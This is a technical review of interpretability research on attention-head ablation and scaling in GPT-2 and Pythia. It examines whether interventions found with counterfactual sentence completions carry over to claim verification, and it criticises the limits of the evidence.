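# Does pruning attention heads reveal the same mechanisms in sentence completion and claim verification?

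## Attention heads, ablation and two ways of asking for the same fact

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by working out its internal computations. A common method for language models is to change one small part while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have used this method to look for the parts that handle facts, such as who employs a given person, and they usually pose the fact as a sentence for the model to finish. But fact-checking systems give the model a claim, often with some evidence, and ask for a verdict. A mechanism that researchers find with sentence completion may not be one the model also uses to judge claims.

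Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) tested this in a short appendix to *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They applied an intervention that other researchers had designed for sentence completion to Pythia 6.9B, an open language model. The results were almost the same after they turned the sentences into claims to verify. How much this shows depends on what the intervention changes inside the model and what people mean by "the same mechanism".

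### How a transformer predicts a token

Pythia, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied the picture of this process that much later work uses. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a token, it adds to it. They call the running total the residual stream, and the layers can pass information to one another only through it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, whose experiment Hagström and colleagues repeated, write the update at layer l as

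xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream after layer l, aˡ is what the layer's attention block adds, and mˡ is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. Applying the rule from the first layer to the last shows that the final stream is the original token vector plus every attention output and every MLP output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this point central to the field. It lets researchers treat a prediction as a sum and ask what each term contributed. In the standard design, the MLP's input already includes the same layer's attention output. Pythia computes the two in parallel from the same input, but the sum has the same form.

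At the end, the model multiplies the stream at the last token by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If "BBC" has a logit 2 higher than "Google", the model gives "BBC" about 7.4 times the probability (e² ≈ 7.4).

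Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. Each attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that appears often in this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in all. Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers of 32, or 1,024. For every token i, a head computes a set of attention weights Aᵢⱼ over the tokens j up to and including i. The weights are positive and sum to 1. They come from comparing a "query" vector at i with a "key" vector at j, so a head can look for a particular kind of token. What the head then does takes three steps:

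1. It multiplies the stream at each token by a matrix V to get a value vector, vⱼ = V xⱼ.
2. It averages the value vectors using the attention weights, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
3. It multiplies the result by a second matrix O and adds hᵢ = O rᵢ to the stream at token i.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The weights A determine where the information comes from, and V and O determine what the head reads and writes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the outputs of all heads in a layer add up, which is why it makes sense to study one head on its own.

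An MLP works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix. Barez and colleagues write that heads usually route and combine information across tokens, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced an example in Pythia 2.8B, using 1,500 athletes whose sport the model could predict correctly. The first two layers gather the pieces of the athlete's name at its last token. MLPs in the next five layers turn the name into a representation from which a simple linear readout can recover the sport. Later heads, mainly head 20 of layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When the team replaced everything after the first seven layers with a linear readout built from this one head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The task was deliberately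 narrow, and the team did not set out to show that every fact works this way.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the contributions add up, but each later layer responds non-linearly to what earlier layers wrote. Changing one head changes the input to the layers after it, which may then write something different. So removing a head that directly adds 2 to a logit will not necessarily lower that logit by 2.

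### What researchers do to a head

Attention weights are easy to plot, and for some years people read the plots as explanations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how this practice fell out of favour after several groups found they could change attention patterns drastically without changing predictions. A head may attend to a word without influencing the answer, so researchers have to intervene on the head to find out whether it does.

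The usual method is ablation, which replaces a head's output with something that carries no information about the current prompt. Li and Janson (2024) compare the main versions in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the head's output on a randomly chosen other prompt. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) implemented resample ablation by shifting the recorded outputs along a batch of 25 inputs, so that each input received another input's output.

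These do not remove the same thing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and the part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation leaves the average in place and removes only the variation. A head that writes much the same vector on every prompt can therefore look important under the first and idle under the second. (Whether either gives a fair measure of importance is a separate dispute.)

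Researchers also have to decide how far the effects of an ablation may spread. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) distinguishes a full ablation, which lets all later computation change, from one that records the attention patterns of a normal run and reuses them for later heads. Under the second method, the ablated head can no longer affect which tokens later heads attend to.

Strictly speaking, pruning removes heads permanently. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) first used what they called masking, which multiplies each head's output by 0 or 1, and found that they could turn off most heads one at a time with little loss in performance. They then deleted half the heads of BERT, an earlier transformer, and it processed large batches of text up to 17.5% faster. Deleting a head has the same result on any prompt as setting its output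 to zero, but researchers prune heads to make a model smaller and ablate them to explain how it works.

Attention scaling, the method of Ortu and colleagues, works differently. It leaves the head in place and multiplies a single attention weight by a factor α:

Aᵢⱼ → α · Aᵢⱼ

They do this after the softmax, so the head's other weights stay the same and the total no longer has to equal 1. The three steps above imply that the head's output changes by (α − 1) · Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ. If nearly all of the head's output comes from token j, a factor of 0 removes almost all of it and a factor of 1 changes nothing. A factor of 5, which Ortu and colleagues settled on, adds four more copies of the output, whereas zero ablation removes the one original copy.

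So attention scaling with a factor above 1 is the opposite of pruning. An invented head makes the difference in sign plain. Suppose it attends to "BBC" in the prompt and lowers the logit of "BBC" by 2, a behaviour that researchers call copy suppression. Suppose also that its average effect over many prompts is to lower that logit by 0.5, and that on one randomly chosen other prompt it would lower it by 0.1. Ignoring how later layers respond, the interventions give:

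| Intervention | Head's contribution to the "BBC" logit | Change in the "BBC" logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation or pruning | 0 | +2.0 |
| Mean ablation | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Resample ablation | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Attention scaling, α = 5 | −10.0 | −8.0 |

All the removals make "BBC" more likely, and the scaling makes it much less likely. This difference matters because researchers use the word "pruning" loosely. Hagström and colleagues describe their appendix as a test of "pruning attention heads", although the Pythia intervention in the experiment they repeated strengthened the heads.

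### One fact in two formats

Both experiments draw their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced to test edits to a model's weights. For example, if someone edits a model to say that the Space Needle is in Rome, the test is whether the model also says so when the prompt is reworded, and whether it still places other Seattle buildings in Seattle. Each of the 21,919 records therefore has a subject, a relation, a true object and a false one, along with rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects.

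Ortu and colleagues put these pairs to another use. They kept only facts whose answer is a single token and which the model already completed correctly, drew 10,000 of them, and put the false version into the prompt. One example, which Hagström and colleagues reprint, concerns the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton:

"Redefine: Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC. Geoffrey Hinton is employed by"

The model has to supply the next token. "Google" is the factual token, the answer the model learned in training. (Hinton left Google in 2023, so "factual" here means true according to the dataset.) "BBC" is the counterfactual token, the false answer given in the prompt. Every prompt in this set contradicts what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict.

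For the verification format, Hagström and colleagues turned the planted falsehood into a claim, "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC", and paired it with evidence that either supports it by repeating it or refutes it by naming Google as the employer. The prompt they tuned for Pythia shows three solved examples, then asks whether the claim is True or False given the evidence, with None allowed if the model cannot tell. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) instead had a language model rewrite CounterFact statements as yes/no questions.

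Completion and verification can test the same fact, but they differ in ways that matter for a head, most obviously in the answers they permit. In completion, "BBC" and "Google" are themselves the candidates, so a head that lowers the logit of "BBC" directly favours "Google". In verification, "BBC" is not a permitted answer, so lowering its logit doesn't change the gap between "True" and "False". If the same head still affects the verdict, it must do so in another way, for instance by changing what later layers receive. Verification also has a third answer, "None", which can take probability from the other two. For the claim that Sony owns Yahoo! Screen, with evidence that repeats it word for word, Pythia 6.9B gave "None" a probability of 0.47, "True" 0.36 and "False" 0.12. Hagström and colleagues picked that example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

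The prompts also differ in where the answer appears. The completion prompt contains "BBC" once, a few words before the end, and the model can answer by copying it. "Google" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to recall it from memory. In the verification prompt, the answer words "True", "False" and "None" appear in the instructions and solved examples, which are the same for every fact. "BBC" appears twice if the evidence supports the claim and once if it refutes it. Attention scaling requires choosing a token to scale attention to, and completion has only one sensible choice. In verification, the experimenter has to choose between "BBC" in the claim and the name in the evidence.

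Finally, verification seems to require a comparison. To use the evidence, the model has to check whether the claim and the evidence name the same employer, which completion does not require. A model could also skip this check by ignoring the evidence and judging from memory, and it would then answer "False" every time, because all the claims are false. With the BBC evidence, memory points to "False" and the prompt points to "True", the same kind of conflict as in completion. With the Google evidence, both point to "False", so there is no conflict. Of the 20,000 claim-evidence pairs that Hagström and colleagues made from CounterFact, therefore, only the 10,000 supporting ones reproduce the situation that Ortu and colleagues studied.

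### Three meanings of "same mechanism"

Hagström and colleagues conclude that "the reformatting leads to no change in the mechanism employed by the model", but they measured the outcome of an intervention. Three different claims separate that measurement from their conclusion.

The weakest claim is that an intervention moves the answer in the same direction and by about the same amount in both formats. In the Hinton example, this would mean that scaling up certain heads turns "BBC" into "Google" about as often as it turns "True" into "False" when the evidence names the BBC. A researcher can test this on a handful of heads without examining the rest of the model.

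A stronger claim is that the same components matter in both formats. Testing three heads cannot establish this, because some of the other 1,021 heads in Pythia 6.9B might matter a great deal for verification and not at all for completion. A researcher has to search the whole model once for each format and compare the results. Such a search usually produces a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computational graph that produces some behaviour. The graph's nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use a more practical test, in which a small part of the network counts as a circuit if it does the task nearly as well by itself as the whole model does. They admit that what counts as a circuit then depends on the search method. *Tracking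 Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops the requirement that a circuit be the smallest such part, because finding the smallest one is computationally intractable.

Networks can behave identically but use different circuits. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), 30 separately trained networks all learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. By the paper's measure, the circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This evidence comes from different networks doing one task, all of them small recurrent networks, an older design, whereas this report is about one network handling two formats.

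The strongest claim is that the shared components do the same computation, meaning that they take the same kind of information and do the same thing with it. A single head can have the same effect in both formats without doing the same computation. Another hypothetical head attends to "BBC" in completion and lowers the logit of "BBC" by 1. In verification, it attends to "BBC" in the claim and raises the logit of "False" by 1, as it would for any employer. The head's matrices are the same in both cases, but its output can differ because the residual stream at "BBC" holds different information in the two prompts. If the planted answer leads by 12 to 10 in both formats without this head, the head changes that lead by 1 in each.

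| State of the head | Completion: "BBC" against "Google" | Verification with BBC evidence: "True" against "False" |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 12 against 10 | 12 against 10 |
| Normal | 11 against 10 | 12 against 11 |
| Scaled by 5 | 7 against 10 | 12 against 15 |

The planted answer's lead is 2, then 1, then −3 in both columns, so the plotted curves would be identical even though the head does different things in the two tasks. In completion it suppresses a particular word, while in verification it favours "False" whatever the claim. A different test case would show the difference. If the model were given the claim that Google employs Hinton, with evidence that agrees, scaling the head up would push the model towards "False", which would be wrong.

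Comparing lists of components can also suggest a difference in mechanism where there may be none. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five smaller Pythia models for one simple copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits looked different for rare and frequent words, but connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also helped on the others. The core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model but the smallest. They found no reliable evidence that the models computed anything different for rare words. Sentence completion and claim verification could likewise yield different-looking circuits and still share a computation.

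## What head interventions found in sentence completion

Researchers had mostly studied factual recall and copying from the prompt separately. Ortu and colleagues put false answers in the prompt so that recall and copying would lead to different answers, then looked for the parts of the model that determine which answer it gives.

Ortu and colleagues ran the experiment on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, with 10,000 prompts for each. A typical prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 preferred the planted answer in 96% of cases and Pythia in about 70%. They meant to keep only facts that the model gets right without the planted sentence. However, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) later found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that GPT-2 gets only about half of the facts in its set right without that sentence.

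The models also gave the true answer more often when the false answer was similar to it in meaning. Ortu and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten groups by this similarity. In the most similar group, Pythia gave the true answer almost 45% of the time, compared with 30% overall.

### Scoring each head

Ortu and colleagues mainly used logit inspection, which many researchers call the logit lens. A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final residual stream. But the matrix can turn any vector of the right length into logits, so researchers can also apply it to the stream at an earlier layer or to a single head's output. Ortu and colleagues warn that the results can mislead, especially in early layers.

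In GPT-2's first layers, the true answer is strongest at the subject. At the second "iPhone", for instance, the first MLP roughly doubles the true answer's average logit, from 0.9 to 1.93. The planted answer is strongest at its own position. By the later layers, both are strongest at the last token, where the model predicts the next word. The planted answer becomes stronger than the true one after about the fifth layer, and the attention blocks contribute more to this lead than the MLPs do.

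To find out which heads were responsible, they gave each one a score. If h is what a head adds to the stream at the last token, its score is

Δ = u(counterfactual) · h − u(factual) · h

where u(t) is the unembedding vector for token t. Each product is the amount the head adds directly to that token's logit. A positive score means that the head favours the planted answer, and a negative score means that it favours the true one. The score leaves out anything the head does indirectly, by changing the input to later layers.

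A few heads dominated in GPT-2. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly favoured the planted answer. (Numbering starts at zero, so L9H6 is head 6 of the tenth layer.) Only L10H7 and L11H10 strongly favoured the true answer, and they made up 33% and 37% of all the negative scores in the network.

The score alone is not enough to conclude that these two heads recall facts, because it is a difference. A head can get −1 by raising "Apple" by 1 or by lowering "Google" by 1. Ortu and colleagues therefore looked at the two logits separately. On average, L10H7 changed the planted answer's logit by −1.13 and L11H10 changed it by −1.05, the lowest values of any heads in the model. Neither head gave the true answer special help, since both added less to its logit than the average for their layers.

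Both suppressing heads attended mainly to the planted answer, as the copying heads did. L9H9 and L10H7 would therefore look alike in a plot of attention weights, even though L9H9 promotes the word it attends to and L10H7 suppresses it. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced this pattern in GPT-2 and obtained similar results in Pythia 6.9B.

### Copy suppression

One of these heads already had a detailed explanation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had studied L10H7 on ordinary web text, with no planted falsehoods. They describe its main job in three steps:

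1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends back to that earlier appearance.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

For example, given the prompt "All's fair in love and", GPT-2's earlier layers predict "love" again. Attention head L10H7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers the logit for repeating it, which makes "war" more likely. Repeating an earlier word is often wrong, so the head improves GPT-2's predictions overall.

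Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated how L10H7 would change the logits if it attended to each token in the vocabulary in turn. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary it attended most strongly to that same token.

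They then tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. Replacing the head's output with its average shifted GPT-2's predictions. Removing everything the head does except copy suppression shifted them 76.9% less. This is unusually good coverage for an explanation of a single component, because it holds across general text and not only on prompts written to bring out the behaviour. They also identified L11H10 as a second head that suppresses copying, but studied it in less depth.

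On this account, L10H7's effect does not depend on which answer is true. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by replacing the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not have lowered accuracy. But GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. Pythia 6.9B also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, usually producing "the" or "also" instead of the answer. Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, conclude that the GPT-2 heads suppress the copying of false answers but promote the copying of true ones, which is hard to reconcile with the falling accuracy on true statements.

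Copy suppression begins with a prediction, the first of its three steps. In the completion prompt about Geoffrey Hinton, the model is predicting "BBC", so the head has something to suppress. In claim verification, where the model must output "True" or "False", it may not be predicting "BBC" at all. A head that worked like L10H7 would then attend to "BBC" only weakly, and multiplying that very small attention weight by five would still leave it small. This would not apply if earlier layers still promoted "BBC" in the verification prompt, or if Pythia's heads had a different trigger.

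Evidence of copy suppression is thinner in Pythia, where McDougall and colleagues found only weaker cases. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) report a clearer case in the 160M, 410M and 1B models, using unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the model has to name the person John gives a drink to. The right continuation is "Mary", and some heads in the trained models help by lowering the logit of the repeated name, "John".

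This suppression forms late in training. For a period early on, the models prefer "John", and in the 160M model the head that will later suppress the name gives it less than 1% of its attention. When Dahiya and Blondin put the trained version of the suppressing head into the early models, they recovered 35 to 68% of the improvement from full training, depending on model size. So Pythia models can learn such heads, although these models were smaller and did a different task.

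### Weakening and strengthening the suppressing heads

A head's score measures only what it adds directly to the logits, so Ortu and colleagues also intervened on the heads. Ablating L10H7 and L11H10 together cut GPT-2's factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. This fits the idea that the heads hold back the planted answer, since the model should then give that answer more often without them. However, GPT-2 gave few factual answers even before the ablation, about 410 out of 10,000 prompts.

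Strengthening the heads had a much larger effect. Attention from the last token to the planted answer was scaled in both heads by factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A factor of 5 raised GPT-2's factual answers from 4% to about 50%. The same intervention on three heads in Pythia, L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, raised factual answers from 30% to about 50%.

The interventions changed only two of 33,264 attention weights in GPT-2 and three of 270,848 in Pythia. No ablation was reported for the Pythia heads, so the causal evidence for Pythia, the model Hagström and colleagues later used for claim verification, comes only from strengthening the heads.

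Campregher and colleagues reran the GPT-2 experiment and counted the factual answers at each setting:

| Factor α on the attention to the planted answer | Factual answers out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 (no change) | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

The count at α = 0 exactly matches the 0.65% that Ortu and colleagues reported for ablation. They don't say how they ablated the heads, but the match suggests that they set these two attention weights to zero and left the rest of each head alone. If so, both of their interventions scaled the same two weights.

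The rise from α = 0 to α = 10 is good evidence that the heads control how often GPT-2 gives the planted answer. To check whether changing any heads would have the same effect, Campregher and colleagues also scaled randomly chosen heads in the same layers. GPT-2 still mostly gave the planted answer for factors up to 10. At α = 100 on the original heads, factual answers almost disappeared because the model was producing words that were neither the planted answer nor the factual one.

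Suppression can produce a true answer without any extra recall, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without the two heads, the logits for the iPhone prompt would be 16 for "Google", 13 for "Apple" and 12 for "the". Each head lowers the "Google" logit by 0.5 and does nothing else. The example ignores how later layers respond and treats these three tokens as the only candidates.

| State of the two heads | "Google" | "Apple" | "the" | Probability of "Apple" |
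|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 16 | 13 | 12 | 5% |
| Normal | 15 | 13 | 12 | 11% |
| Scaled by 5 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 67% |

"Apple", the correct answer, goes from unlikely to most likely while its logit stays at 13. It had ranked second, and the intervention moved it to first by lowering the logit of the top answer, not by adding knowledge about iPhones.

The true answer doesn't always have the next-highest logit. If the model recalled the fact less well and gave "Apple" a logit of 10, the same intervention would make it output "the". Strengthening these heads can therefore bring out knowledge the model already has, but a higher rate of true answers doesn't show where the model stores the facts.

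### A smaller gain on world capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had tried something similar a few months earlier, with less success in this direction. Their prompts stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked what the capital was. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing every country with every other country's capital. Pythia 1.4B gave the capital it had memorised in 43% of cases, the false one from the prompt in 26%, and neither in the rest.

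Yu and colleagues scored heads by a similar logit difference and picked head 7 of layer 15 as the "memory head", the one whose scaling best controlled the memorised answer. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7, which reverses the sign of the head's output, cut memorised answers to 4% and raised answers from the prompt to 86%. But scaling the head up raised memorised answers only to 50%. They suggest that changing attention may not be enough, since earlier research had tied stored facts to the MLPs.

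Ortu and colleagues offer three possible reasons for their larger gains: they used a wider range of topics, which let them select fewer and more specialised heads; their prompts had a different form; and they changed the attention to a single token. They did not run experiments to separate these explanations.

A head that researchers choose using only capital cities may be of little use for questions about companies, and two findings from Yu and colleagues give this some support. The weights of their memory head mainly promoted geographical words. When they applied the same scaling to CounterFact, whose facts cover many subjects, both memorised and planted answers became less common and invalid ones increased.

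Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models without the head interventions, and found that rewording the question could shift the share of memorised answers by tens of percentage points. Comparing rates between the two studies is therefore risky, but this finding doesn't show whether different heads were involved.

The third reason is that scaling a head's value vectors can have a different effect from scaling one attention weight. A head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. Multiplying all its value vectors by 5 multiplies the whole sum by 5, while multiplying one attention weight by 5 changes only that token's contribution. The effects are nearly the same if the head attends almost entirely to the planted answer, but they differ if it also attends to other tokens, such as the name of the country.

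The gap between the studies is also smaller than it looks, because the planted answer won at different rates before suppression. Suppression can help only on prompts where the planted answer would otherwise win. Those were 26% of prompts in the capitals experiment, where suppression raised memorised answers by 7 points, or 27% of the possible gain if the whole increase came from those prompts. In Pythia 6.9B, the planted answer won about 70% of the time, and suppression raised factual answers by about 20 points, or 29% of the possible gain. GPT-2 is the exception, with nearly half of the possible gain. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the two Pythia results may not conflict much.

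*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes a method that prunes "memory heads" to make a model follow the prompt, or "context heads" to make it rely on what it learned. To get more factual answers with this method, a researcher prunes the context heads, whereas Ortu and colleagues strengthened the heads that suppress copying.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that such labels can depend on the prompt. Using Gemma 2B, again on capital cities, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of a planted false answer when a single sentence stated it. They then replaced the sentence with a paragraph supporting the same answer. For two of the four heads, removal now lowered that probability. Removing one of these two, head 3 of layer 9, raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it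 by 0.17 with the paragraph.

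## The same intervention applied to claim verification

Hagström and colleagues report that the heads behave almost the same when a sentence is turned into a claim, even though this changes the prompt far more than replacing one planted sentence with a paragraph does. Their evidence is an appendix of two sentences and one plot, in a paper mainly about something else.

### Why they turned the sentences into claims

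The paper, which Hagström and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2025, studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. Researchers had mostly studied how models use the added text with artificial examples, so Hagström and colleagues built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs of a real claim and a passage of evidence. The 1,329 claims come from seven fact-checking sources, and most of the evidence comes from web searches. Annotators marked whether each passage supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient to decide.

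They wanted to compare DRUID with two artificial datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA. (In ConflictQA, language models wrote the claims and much of the evidence.) To put all three in the same format, they recast the artificial datasets as claims with evidence. They argue that this loses no information, because in every case the model either answers in line with the evidence or doesn't. The head experiment supports this. If recasting changed how a model handles the evidence, results on the recast data would have little bearing on earlier work with sentence completion.

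The paper turns each of the 10,000 planted falsehoods in CounterFact into a claim, with either supporting or refuting evidence. In the printed examples, the prompt no longer includes "Redefine:", the instruction to treat the planted statement as a new definition.

The paper's other experiments use both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the head experiment covers only Pythia. It also covers only CounterFact, although the paper relies on its result to justify recasting ConflictQA too. Evidence averages 570 characters in ConflictQA, compared with 45 in CounterFact.

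### From "largely unaffected" to "no change in the mechanism"

In the appendix, Hagström and colleagues write that the effects of pruning heads are "largely unaffected" by the new format. The text gives no numbers and doesn't specify the heads, the prompt, the kind of evidence or the output tokens that the plot compares.

It is unclear whether "pruning" here means strengthening the heads or removing them. Strengthening is more likely, because the paper describes its method as the approach of Ortu and colleagues. In that case, the shared effect is a move away from the planted answer. If "pruning" means removal, the effect should be a move toward the planted answer, and there would be no published Pythia result to compare it with.

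The paper states the result more confidently in some places than in others. The appendix describes only effects, while the main text concludes that the mechanism itself does not change. The limitations section is more cautious. It says that intervention methods "easily transfer" to the recast data, and that this suggests "some findings" may hold across tasks.

If the appendix's claim is right, it is useful because someone who wants Pythia to rely less on a planted statement could use sentence completion to find which heads to prune, then prune the same heads for claim verification without a new search. The two formats would share a mechanism only in the weakest sense, that pruning has the same effect in both, and only for one model and one collection of short statements.

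The main text's conclusion assumes that heads with the same effect in two tasks must be doing the same thing in both. This assumption has some support, because the original intervention changed only one attention weight in each of three heads, out of 1,024 heads in the model. If most other heads would not have had the same effect, it would be a strange coincidence for those three to control verdicts too while having nothing to do with how the model used the planted answer. But it takes a control experiment to establish that most other heads lack this effect. Without one, the intervention may have disrupted something that both tasks need, even if they work in different ways.

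The result also leaves the other 1,021 heads unexamined, so it can't show that the same components matter in both formats.

### How suppressing "BBC" could change a verdict

In sentence completion, the heads that Ortu and colleagues strengthened seem to work by lowering the planted answer's logit. That alone cannot turn "True" into "False". In an invented example where the only candidate tokens are "BBC", "True" and "False", an intervention that lowers only the logit of "BBC", by 8, leaves the logits of "True" and "False" unchanged.

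| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 12 | 70.5% | 12 | 73.1% |
| "False" | 11 | 25.9% | 11 | 26.9% |
| "BBC" | 9 | 3.5% | 1 | under 0.1% |

"True" and "False" split the probability that "BBC" loses, and "True" stays about 2.7 times as likely as "False". In completion, the same drop of 8 would have put "Google" ahead of "BBC" in most prompts where the two were close.

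The formula for attention scaling gives the general condition. Ignoring a rescaling step before the unembedding, the direct change in the gap between the two verdicts is

(α − 1) · A · [u(True) − u(False)] · O V x

where u(t) is again the unembedding vector for token t, A is the attention weight on the scaled token and x is the residual stream at that token. A head that only suppresses "BBC" writes a vector pointing away from u(BBC). There is no obvious reason for that vector to line up with the difference between "True" and "False". If strengthening the heads really changes verdicts as much as it changes completions, the effect probably takes another route.

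Later layers may carry the effect. The three heads that Ortu and colleagues used are in layers 17, 20 and 21, and Pythia's last layer is 31, so at least ten layers follow them. Suppose these layers check the employer in the claim against an employer recorded in the residual stream at the last token. Suppressing "BBC" in that record could make the check fail and turn "True" into "False". The heads would then have the same function in both formats, but different layers would use the result. This reading is the most favourable to the main text, though even here the whole mechanism would include a check that completion doesn't need.

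But the model may not compare the claim with the evidence at the last token. Ortu and colleagues scaled only attention from the last token, which doesn't affect the computation at earlier tokens. In the verification prompts that Hagström and colleagues print, the claim comes before the evidence, so the model can compare the two employers while processing the evidence. At "Answer:", it may only need to retrieve the result. A head that attends to "BBC" in the evidence would then carry something like "these match" instead of the name of a company. Scaling that head could still change the verdict, but its function would be different from its function in completion.

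A third explanation is that multiplying an attention weight by five simply disrupts the model, perhaps by pushing the residual stream into a state that later layers handle badly. This is less likely to be mistaken for a real effect in sentence completion, because Pythia has about 50,000 possible tokens and a disrupted model is unlikely to produce "Google" by accident. Campregher and colleagues could see the disruption at large factors because the models began to produce words that were neither answer. Claim verification has only two or three acceptable answers. If a plot compares only "True" with "False", a disrupted model still appears to be choosing between them, and the result will often be "False".

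Copy suppression depends on the model being about to repeat the word, but at the end of a verification prompt the model should be about to output a verdict. An effect of the same size in both formats would therefore be evidence that the Pythia heads are not simple copy suppressors.

If the plot compares the logits of "BBC" and "Google" in the verification prompt instead of "True" and "False", there is no puzzle, because the heads could act on the "BBC" and "Google" logits directly, as they do in completion. But the result would then concern two words that the model was not supposed to output, so it would not be evidence about the model's verdicts.

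### Every recast claim is false

The recast dataset poses a separate problem for tests that do score verdicts. All 10,000 claims are false because Ortu and colleagues planted a falsehood in every prompt. "False" is therefore always the factual answer, so an intervention that made the model answer "False" more often for any reason would appear to bring out the model's knowledge.

Sentence completion doesn't have this problem. The factual answer is "Google" for Geoffrey Hinton and "Apple" for the iPhone, and a general preference for one word couldn't produce both.

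The recast claims do little to distinguish between two explanations of the heads' effect. Strengthening the heads may make the model ignore the evidence and rely on what it learned in training, or it may make the model answer "False" whatever the prompt contains. The table assumes a model that knows the dataset's answer for Hinton's employer, Google, and normally follows the evidence.

| Claim: Hinton is employed by | Evidence names | Normal verdict | Verdict if the model ignores the evidence | Verdict if it always favours "False" |
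|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | BBC | True | False | False |
| BBC | Google | False | False | False |
| Google | Google | True | True | False |
| Google | BBC | False | True | False |

The recast data includes only claims from the first two rows, and the explanations predict the same verdicts on those. Claims from the last two rows would distinguish between the explanations. Creating those claims would take little work because every record already contains the true answer.

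The same ambiguity affects another number in the paper. When given no evidence, Llama 3.1 8B rejected the claim in 97.41% of the CounterFact pairs with supporting evidence. Llama may know nearly all of these facts, or it may tend to reject short, odd statements, and the CounterFact results alone can't show which. The ConflictQA results help somewhat, because Llama accepted the claim in 71.16% of the pairs with refuting evidence, so it doesn't answer "False" to everything. The head experiment has no comparable check with true claims.

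### Pythia's use of evidence depends on the prompt

An intervention that makes a model rely less on the evidence can have a large effect only if the model was already relying on it. In completion, Pythia gave the planted answer about 70% of the time. Its behaviour in verification is less clear and changes with the wording of the prompt.

Hagström and colleagues measure reliance on evidence with a score they call accumulated context usage. They take the probabilities of "True", "False" and "None" with and without evidence, and divide each change by the largest change possible in that direction. If an answer's probability goes from P₀ to P₁, the scaled change is

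- (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀) if the probability rises
- (P₁ − P₀) / P₀ if it falls

They then add the scaled change for the answer that the evidence favours and subtract the changes for the other two.

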